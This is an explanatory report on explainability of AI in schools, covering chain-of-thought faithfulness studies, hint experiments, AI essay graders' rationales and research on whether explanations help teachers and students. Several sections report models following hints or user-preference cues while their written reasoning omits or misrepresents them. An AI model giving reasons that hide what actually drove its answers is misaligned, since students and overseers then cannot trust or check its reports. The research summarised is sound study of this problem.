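Some proposed uses in schools rely on explanations that a teacher who knows the subject can check. For example, Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar (2026), in *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*, want models that write multiple-choice questions to explain why the correct option is correct and why each of the others is wrong. They add that such explanations are not enough by themselves, because they can be fluent but partly incorrect, or inconsistent with the model's underlying decisions.

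### Reasons before and after the answer

A model can write its reasons before or after its answer. Reasoning written first is called a chain of thought, and it can affect the answer. For example, if a grading model writes that the second claim has no source, that sentence is part of the input when the model picks the grade. Developers train many current models to write a long chain of thought before answering, although users often see only a summary of it.

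Reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer. A model that has already given an essay a "C" continues with comments that suit a C. Its reasons may still be accurate, since whatever led to the grade may also shape the comments, but this isn't guaranteed.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, which often but not always gives some insight into their reasoning. Training does little to make a chain of thought match the model's actual reasoning more closely. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, training scores a chain of thought by the answer, and a model can reach the answer through reasoning that the chain of thought doesn't show.

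Suppose developers reward an essay grader whenever its grade matches a teacher's. One version grades on evidence and another on length, but both write the same comments about evidence. If longer essays usually contain more evidence, the two versions earn nearly the same reward. Rewarding comments that teachers like would not distinguish them either, because their comments are identical.

### The hint experiment

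Researchers cannot list all the causes of a model's answer, but they can add one and see whether the model admits it. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
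4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it acknowledges the hint.

The result is a mention rate:

mention rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If 40 answers change when a hint is added, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those cases, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. Only the hint differs between the two runs, so it probably caused most of the changes, though models also change some answers by chance.

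*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential early experiment that Miles Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. They wrote prompts in which the correct option in every example question was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions where it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever answer the model had picked.

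In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25 per cent of the hints it followed, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged about 39 per cent.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the DeepSeek figure. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, got 74.8 per cent for the same model with more explicit hints. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also found a much higher rate. Part of the reason may be the choice of judge, the language model used to decide whether each piece of reasoning acknowledges the hint. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the rate was close to Chen's figure, but with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 it was much higher for the same transcripts. Mention rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

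### Mention rates in 2026

Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied nearly as much with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Mention rate |
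|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to mention the hints that most resemble what a school's grader might see, such as an earlier mark or a teacher's opinion.

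Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for key words. The reasoning referred to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, while the final answer did so in only 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A keyword search is a crude measure, but the gap is large, and a student usually receives only the final answer.

The Redwood project covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written that its newer models hardly used hints any more, which made the experiment uninformative. The project found that all of them still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them fairly often, and their output rarely mentioned it. However, the companies release only summaries of the newest models' reasoning, which may omit acknowledgements that the full text contained.

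A model's written reasoning is also less likely to disclose what shaped an answer when the information comes from somewhere other than the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models evidence of a person's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a search through emails, notes and similar files. They then counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than counting mentions of the preference. For all 15 models, the rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the same text came from a search. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably raise the rate. A tutoring program that looks up a student's file could similarly adjust its feedback to what it finds there without disclosing the adjustment.

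Training can also change how a model responds to a hint. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish the model from each stage of training. The version trained on worked examples did not acknowledge 43 per cent of the hints it followed. It often wrote that its own calculation disagreed with the hint but that it would use the hint anyway. The next version, trained to prefer better responses over worse ones, followed fewer hints but did not acknowledge 57 per cent of those it followed. It often reworked its argument until it arrived at the hinted answer. This is one family of models, but it shows that training meant to improve a model's responses can make its stated reasons less open.

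### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

A chain of thought is more informative when the model cannot reach the answer without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed this idea in 2025, and Dhoot and colleagues tested it on 11 models. They used simple hints, which gave the answer, and complex hints, which required a calculation, such as numbering the letters from A = 0, adding X and D, and taking the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which stands for option C.

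Dhoot and colleagues measured how often each model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it picked the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models. The largest difference was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different type of complex hint from the others.

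This is encouraging for developers who read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour that takes planning. But the experiment cannot show whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't work them out without writing down the steps or because they were less inclined to follow them. Models also differ in how much they need written reasoning. When a hint required multiplying large numbers, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by no more than 12. Opus 4.8 could do most of these calculations without writing anything down.

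### Does written reasoning count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has checked it. They expect its steps to affect the answer and to include every critical cause, but not to report every calculation inside the model. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods relied on the text as an account of how the model worked, although they used a language model to classify the papers.

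In research on attribution graphs, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to choose an intermediate value of 0.8. The derivation left out the hint and misrepresented where the 0.8 came from.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that most hint experiments show only that the reasoning is incomplete, as any short text about a network's calculations must be. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. The text had therefore contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

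They also had models answer each question repeatedly. When the hint came from a professor, one small model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A model with only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would do about as well, because the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent, and repetition barely helped with hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks.

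Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false, and a developer can learn a lot from an incomplete account. But a student who disputes a grade usually gets one explanation, and if it omits the factor that decided the grade, the rest is of little use to them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge explanations by whether they help people predict what a model will do next. One model answers a question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

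gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information that an outsider could not guess.

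However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women.

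### Reasons given for grades

A language model may need little written reasoning to grade an essay. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 small language models as they scored answers from a Taiwanese test of English. They recorded each model's internal activations just before it would write a score. For the longest essays, the activations at the best layer accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in human examiners' scores. Much of the information needed for a grade was present before the models wrote anything, though this does not prove that they used it.

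They also tested whether the models scored grammar, vocabulary and other criteria separately. They took essays with deliberately worsened grammar and shifted the models' activations along a direction that represented grammar. Using the vocabulary direction instead changed the score by about as much, with an advantage of only about 2 per cent for the matching direction. If larger graders work the same way, a comment explaining that an essay lost two marks for grammar and one for vocabulary describes a division the model never made. Huang and colleagues did not test written comments, and their models lacked the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They note that human examiners also tend to let an overall impression affect every criterion.

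The reason given for a score can also leave the size of the penalty unexplained. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes one answer from a Thai law exam that did not cite the decisive section of the law. One human examiner gave the answer a 1 and named this omission as the reason. Claude 4.6 Opus noted the same omission, also called the section decisive, and gave 5.5. Two other examiners gave 7 and 8. A candidate could not have worked out the score from Claude's comment alone, though a single answer cannot show how often this happens.

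Common ways of evaluating graders' comments do not test faithfulness. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measured how similar the models' reasons were to human raters' reasons. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) includes a form for rating whether a comment fits the essay's strengths and weaknesses. A grader that relied on essay length could do well on both measures if it wrote sensible comments about the essay's evidence.

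Asking a chatbot for reasons may still improve its grading. Yaacoub and colleagues cite research in which models were better at judging work when they also explained their judgements, although the research covered general evaluation tasks rather than essays. The reasons can help only if the chatbot writes them before it gives the grade. A school could test this by having the chatbot grade the same essays with and without writing reasons first, and comparing both sets of grades with its teachers' marks.

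A school could also adapt the hint experiment. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) applies it to moral judgements by putting a sentence about an expert's opinion before the question. A teacher could have the chatbot grade 50 essays several times, then grade them again with a note that an earlier marker gave each one a C. If the grades move towards C and the comments discuss only the essays, the comments have left out a cause of the grades.

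### True reasons that do not help

Organisations also use language models to explain decisions made by other software. The correct reasons can be known exactly when that software follows written rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested 20 models on denials under seven sets of rules, including American rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each model received the rules, the request and the decision, and wrote an explanation.

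In one case, a family that applied for public housing had assets over the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high, but if the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, the software would have refused again because of the home.

The school's early-warning score could cause the same problem. With the threshold at 0.50, a student with low attendance and low quiz marks can clear the flag by improving either one. If the school lowered the threshold to 0.25, improving attendance alone would leave the student at 0.40 and still flagged, even though "Your attendance is low" would be a true reason for the flag.

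Arunkumar counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited would get the same request approved. For cases with several reasons for denial, the results were:

| Models | Useful explanations |
|---|---|
| Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |
| Four open models with 27 to 32 billion weights | 44–97% |
| Eleven open models with 8 to 21 billion weights | 23–70% |

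When a request had four or more independent reasons for denial, the commercial models' average fell to 84 per cent. The test is also lenient, because an explanation can pass by naming the right facts without saying how to change them. When 13 of the models gave advice directly to the person, following it exactly succeeded in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases.

Three language models acting as judges rated the explanations for correctness, meaning whether the reasons given were true. They gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, with similar scores for useful and useless ones. When Arunkumar instead asked the judges whether acting on an explanation would work, the best judge separated useful explanations from useless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97.

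Asking a model to name every rule behind the denial helped all 14 open models that had room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three small models what the person should change made almost no difference. Those three did best when Arunkumar worked out all the reasons from the rules and put them in the prompt, which raised their average to 95 per cent. A school with a published scoring formula could likewise calculate which changes would clear a flag and use the chatbot only to phrase them.

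## Do explanations help teachers and students?

An explanation can help people in several ways, and experiments often measure only one. Teachers may like an explanation because it is clear, or trust a system more because its output comes with an explanation. They may also use the system better, following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Students may also learn more.

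Explanations can make an AI's help seem more useful without improving people's performance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with an AI's suggested answers. Among those who also saw explanations written by a person, 63 per cent said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only the answers and the AI's confidence scores. The two groups did about equally well on the questions.

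Students can also rely more on a tool they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who thought teaching assistants were more reliable than chatbots but used chatbots more. One student called AI "terrible at math" and still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning. Others were afraid of looking foolish in front of a teacher. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but a better explanation would do little to help students who choose a chatbot because it is private and always available.

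*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments and sorted their measures into participants' views of the explanation, their views of the system, their acceptance of its advice, and the results of the task. Most of the experiments took place online and few in real workplaces, so most of the evidence is about volunteers who will never meet the people they make decisions about. Many experiments also used mock-ups or scripted advice instead of a working AI system.

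### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A teacher who receives advice from a system can make two kinds of mistake.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher follows it | Good decision | Overreliance |
| The teacher rejects it | Underreliance | Good decision |

An explanation is useful only if it helps the teacher tell good advice from bad. Reducing overreliance or underreliance alone is not enough, since a teacher can avoid the first by ignoring the system and the second by always following its advice.

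Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, tested this on a task much like that of a school's early-warning system. They showed 283 people the records of Portuguese university students, including grades, family background and debts, and asked them to predict who would drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds in 48 per cent of cases where it was right and 34 per cent where it was wrong.

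A gap of 14 points is better than none, but it may be too small to make a person's judgement worth adding. Suppose a teacher and a system disagree about 100 students, and the system is right about 60 of them. A teacher who always accepts the system's advice gets 60 right, and one who never does gets 40. A teacher who accepts it as often as Spillner's participants did gets about 55 right, 29 by accepting good advice and 26 by rejecting bad advice. To beat the system while accepting 48 per cent of its good advice, the teacher would have to accept less than 22 per cent of its bad advice.

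The participants' results were similar. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the advice to 72.3 per cent after it, but the AI alone was about 73 per cent accurate.

### Seeing inside the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people spot a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some saw how much the formula added for each bathroom, each square foot and so on, while others saw only its prediction. The versions almost always gave the same predictions for the apartments in the test, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

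People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what price the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula's price for it was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula, and so could see why it was wrong, corrected the mistake less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted them from the odd layout. In the last experiment, some participants saw a message saying the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference essentially disappeared.

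The case for interpretable models still holds despite these results, because experts can also check such a model before a school buys it. But a teacher who can read the formula behind an early-warning score may overlook that a particular student was in hospital. A note that the student's absences are unusual, or that the school has recorded a reason for them, might help more than the formula.

### How explanations make wrong answers convincing

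Earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone identified them 87 per cent of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results, whether or not they understand the explanation.

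Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered the law school questions. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions.

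The AI's advice improved results on all three tasks, but explanations did not improve them further. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's confidence and 88 per cent when they also saw its explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help people when that answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions, but more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes about books were easy to see, so people learned to be wary of it.

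An explanation of this kind presents only the evidence for the AI's answer. If a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI highlights the praise, a reader may never reach the complaint. Essay-grading software could mislead a teacher in the same way by highlighting two unsupported claims in an essay whose other eight claims have good sources.

People can also be persuaded by an explanation they have barely read. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of participants missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer on that question, so they had little reason to read further. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them. A teacher would probably do the same, so explanations offer little protection against mistakes that the teacher and the system share.

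The effect of a written explanation depended on who read it. The figures below show how often participants deferred to the AI after reading one.

| Participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No previous experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Previous experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People new to AI found the text almost equally convincing whether the advice was good or bad. Experienced users were better at telling good advice from bad, but bar charts misled them. When advice came with a chart, they deferred to 59 per cent of the bad advice and 53 per cent of the good.

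Spillner and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and the formats are hard to compare fairly. The groups with no explanation or with highlighting took part in a first round, with advice the researchers had scripted. The groups with text or charts took part later and used a real model. None of the participants was an expert in student support, though 108 were students.

### What the averages show

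Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support the main finding that explanations add little to the AI's advice. They usually report the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

effect = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

If teachers averaged 70 on a test of their decisions, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect size of 0.5 would raise the average to 75.

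*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. People who had both an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no help, by 0.52. Their advantage over people who had only the advice was just 0.09, or less than one point on the teachers' test. That advantage was 0.05 in the most carefully run studies, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias. Attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ reliably from one another.

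In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than alone, using 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (an effect size of 0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results.

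Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people who could identify 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly worked with an AI that could identify 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. The AI was equally accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people working alone were right only 55 per cent of the time. Together they reached 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. By this reasoning, an experienced teacher marking essays in their own subject has a better chance of catching a system's mistakes than an administrator checking a list of people they don't know.

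The kind of work may matter too. Combining people and AI reduced performance on average when people had to choose between options. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was too uncertain to rely on. Still, AI might be more useful for drafting feedback for a teacher to edit than for suggesting a grade for the teacher to approve.

*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 studies of heatmaps, reports that they sometimes help, but that studies often found no effect or even harm. Heatmaps helped more often when the task was about the AI than when it was about the pictures themselves. A developer looking for faults in a system may therefore get more from a heatmap than someone using it to make a decision.

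### When people think before they agree

Several changes to how people receive advice seem to reduce overreliance, such as having them decide before they see it. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that compared ordinary explanations with this design and two others that made people think first. The three designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. A vendor that chose between explanations and these designs by surveying its customers could therefore pick the less effective option.

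Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found signs that deciding first helps. In one of their experiments, people estimated every apartment's price before they saw the model. Those who could see the formula corrected the model's large mistakes better than similar participants had in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms.

Deciding first protects people from bad advice, but it can also make them reject good advice. The longer Spillner's participants spent on their own answer, the less likely they were to change it. A teacher who has spent ten minutes deciding that an essay deserves a B may reject a correct warning that the essay doesn't answer the question.

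Another approach is to give people reasons against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues tried explanations that gave reasons for only the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and for its top two answers when it was not. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their final answers were no more accurate. People gain little from doubting a suggestion if they can't work out the right answer themselves.

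Reinhard and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations have reduced overreliance among experts and laypeople, but Haag found no average gain in accuracy from counterfactuals. People who reject more bad advice may also reject more good advice, so a study of overreliance should report how often people reject each.

Explanations are probably most useful when they point to something the person can check quickly. If essay software flags a missing source in the third paragraph, the teacher can check the paragraph, but a note that the paragraph lowered the score by 0.12 gives the teacher nothing to look for.

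### Explained hints in a tutoring program

Some of the most detailed evidence from education comes from a program that teaches university students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, puzzles in which every choice must fit a set of rules. The program tracks how a student uses it and offers hints. In an early trial with two groups of 19 students, those who received hints learned more than those who did not.

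Cristina Conati and colleagues then added explanations, which they describe in *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019). The program compares a student's behaviour with rules drawn from earlier students who learned a lot or a little. Each rule has a weight, and the student's score for a group is

score = weights of the rules that match the student / weights of all the rules for that group

In one example, the student matched rules worth 432 of the 1,383 points for low learners, a score of about 0.31, and none of the 376 points for high learners. The program therefore predicted that the student would learn little and suggested using the reset button less often. A student who clicked "Why am I delivered this hint?" could read up to six pages about this process, including the calculation.

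Conati and colleagues recruited 72 students, but the program gave no hints to 25 of them because it classified them as doing well. That left 30 students who got hints and could open explanations, and 17 who got only hints. Students with access to explanations trusted the hints more, found them more useful and were more willing to use them again.

The effect of explanations on learning depended on students' conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes being organised and working steadily towards goals. Students who scored low on this trait learned more with explanations, while more conscientious students learned more without them. This finding is tentative because the researchers measured eleven traits in only 47 students, and comparisons across so many traits will sometimes show differences by chance. The students also used the program for only one session.

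The program's predictions can also be wrong. In an earlier test, it put about 84 per cent of students in the right group. A student who is doing well could therefore read a detailed and faithful explanation of why the program classed them as likely to learn little.

Many students do not read explanations. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) recruited students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of difficult thinking. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation appeared automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged them to keep reading if they closed it within 27 seconds. Another 16 had to open the explanation themselves, and only seven did. The first group looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for the second group, and learned more.

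This is encouraging, but both groups had access to explanations, so the study compares two ways of offering them and can't show that explanations are better than none. The two students in the second group who spent by far the longest reading the later pages learned very little. They may have struggled with the material and looked for help in the explanations, or reading the explanations may have left them less time for the puzzles.

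Shorter explanations can work too. Bahel and colleagues cite a study of a probability tutor that recommended whether students should solve a problem alone, work on it with the program or watch the program solve it. The tutor gave a one-sentence reason, worded differently for students who wanted to learn and those who wanted to finish quickly, and these reasons improved learning. They told students why a suggestion was worth following, which is probably more useful to most students than knowing how an algorithm produced it.

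Younger students may respond differently. In 2022 Jeroen Ooge and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 37 adolescents on a website that recommended maths exercises. Some saw a real explanation for each recommendation, some saw a placebo explanation with no real information, and some saw no explanation. Real explanations increased trust on a questionnaire that covered several aspects, such as competence and honesty, but not on a single direct question about trust. The experiment studied first impressions of the website, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone learn maths.

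### What teachers make of explanations

Teachers, unlike students, have to decide whether a prediction about somebody else is credible. In 2023 Swamy and colleagues interviewed 26 university teachers about LIME and SHAP explanations for predictions of student success. The two methods highlighted different factors, and the teachers did not agree on which explanations to trust. The interviews recorded the teachers' opinions, so they cannot show whether either method would have led to better decisions. A vendor that chose the method teachers preferred could also end up with explanations that are plausible but not faithful to the model, a risk Lipton warned about.

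Better results have come from AI tools that give teachers information about their own lessons. *Report from Workshop on Dialogue alongside Artificial Intelligence* (McKenna, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the University of Hong Kong that turns classroom videos into charts of who spoke, what kinds of question the teacher asked and how long the teacher waited for answers. In a randomised trial, teachers who reviewed their lessons with these charts led richer discussions than teachers who reviewed ordinary videos, and their students learned more.

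The workshop report gives only a short, second-hand account of that trial. The charts describe what happened in a lesson and do not explain an AI's decision, so we can learn little about LIME or SHAP from the result. But it suggests that teachers can use information they can check and act on. For example, a teacher who learns that they wait less than a second for an answer can check the video and wait longer next time.

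None of the studies of explained predictions described here measured whether teachers made better decisions about real students. The closest is Spillner and colleagues' dropout task, in which online volunteers decided who should get help, but no students actually received it. A stronger test would give some teachers flags with explanations and others flags alone, then compare which students they chose to help and how those students did.

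### The European recommendations

The European Digital Education Hub, an online community for educators that the European Commission set up, published *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge et al., 2025), a report by a working group of its members. Bellas, Ooge and colleagues observe that most people do not know they need explanations. For example, nobody asks photo software why it removed a background in a certain way. They argue that AI is different because it can take over decisions that people used to make, and because its output may be wrong even when the software is working normally.

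They ask different things of different people:

- *Developers* should publish information about the training data and the model's design, and systems should include explanations of how accurate their outputs are.
- *Teachers* should be able to tell students, parents and colleagues why they use a particular AI tool.
- *Learners* should gain the skills to judge whether a system deserves trust, including knowing what to ask it and how to understand the answer.

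A school leader who buys a tool for everyone would need to give the same reasons as a teacher who chooses one, but would be more likely to get test results from the vendor.

The evidence supports the request for information about accuracy fairly well. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people did as well when they saw only the AI's confidence as when they also saw an explanation, and confidence is much quicker to read. Showing confidence doesn't solve overreliance, though, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from it.

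The duty to give reasons for using a tool is also sensible, because a teacher can meet it without understanding a neural network. A teacher might say that the software finds spelling mistakes reliably, that it does not set grades, and that students can ask for a second opinion. Parents would learn more from this about what will happen to their child than they would from a heatmap.

Explanations often made people agree with the AI more, including when it was wrong. This evidence does not support the suggestion by Bellas and colleagues that a clear explanation can guarantee that AI assists people rather than deciding for them. A teacher who accepts every flag because the reasons sound sensible is letting the AI decide, even if those reasons are clear.

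### What should teachers know about AI?

Bellas and colleagues expect education to give people the knowledge to question AI systems. There is some evidence that familiarity helps. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people with experience of AI gave way to 32 per cent of its bad advice, compared with 40 per cent for people without. But the experienced group also gave way to slightly less of its good advice, 47 per cent compared with 51. Most of the difference was therefore due to general scepticism, and experienced people were only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. The participants reported their own experience, so we can't tell from the study what a training course would achieve.

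*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) argues that schools should teach calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. In one of its lessons, students sort cards with pictures of animals, draw their rules as a decision tree, and write the tree as a program. Students see where the rules come from and can find an animal that breaks them.

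Few lessons go this far. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities about machine learning. Almost 60 per cent of its entries for the most common kind of machine learning involved only pressing buttons or using a finished model. Students who train an image classifier by pressing a button may learn that it works without learning when it fails. The proposal to teach calibrated trust seems reasonable, but it rests on theory and on research about related skills, not on a trial showing that the lessons improve people's use of AI.

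Teachers who have to use an early-warning system next term need to know what information the system has, how often its flags are wrong, and what they know about a student that is missing from its data. Knowing how backpropagation works will not help them decide whether to believe a flag. A teacher who knows that most flags are wrong, as in the invented test results earlier, will treat a flag as a reason to look into a case. An hour of training is enough to explain this.

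### An explanation a teacher can use

The evidence favours explanations that help teachers check a judgement over ones that describe the model. Three things seem most useful.

**Reasons are more useful when they refer to the rubric or the skill.** Suppose software suggests two marks out of five for evidence. If the reason given is "The second and fourth claims have no source", the teacher can see where to look and the student can see what to fix. A list of words with positive and negative numbers doesn't help with either. In maths, "got three of the last four questions on adding fractions wrong" is better than a score for general ability. Such a reason may still not be what produced the mark, as the tests of AI graders' comments showed. But the teacher can check the claims, and either reject the reason immediately if they do have sources or decide how many marks to deduct if they don't.

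Teachers should be able to see which of the system's judgements are uncertain. Bayesian knowledge tracing shows this directly, because its output is the probability that a student has mastered a skill. Neural networks often give confidence scores that are too high or too low. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's scores using examples with known answers, so that the scores would better match how often it was right. Schools should ask vendors whether they have made this kind of correction, and whether they have checked it on students like the school's own. If a chatbot grades the same essay three times and gives it a B, a C and a D, the spread is a useful warning, but three matching grades could still all be wrong.

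Teachers need a way to override the system because they often know things that are not in the data. In another project from the workshop report, ChatGPT picked out moments in lesson transcripts for teachers to discuss with their coaches. It sometimes criticised a choice that a coach who knew the class would have recognised as a good one. Similarly, a teacher using an early-warning system needs to be able to easily record that a student's absences were for hospital appointments and remove the flag. Most flags will stay if removing one takes ten minutes and a manager's signature but accepting it takes one click.

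For important decisions, such as final grades or compulsory summer school, the school could hide the system's suggestion until the teacher has recorded a view. Doing this for every piece of homework would use up most of the time the software saves. The school should also record teachers' overrides and compare them with what happened later. If teachers removed 40 flags and 15 of those students failed, some of the overrides were probably mistakes. If most of the removed flags involved excused absences and those students passed, the school should correct the attendance data so that the next teacher does not have to override the same error.

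## What does the law require to be explained?

European law entitles different people to different information about an AI system. A school that buys grading software should get instructions that describe the system and its accuracy. A student whose grade depends on the software may have a right to reasons for the grade. A regulator can demand technical documentation that neither the school nor the student will see. A vendor or school can meet one of these duties and fail another. For example, a 200-page technical file written for a regulator will not tell a student why an essay got a C.

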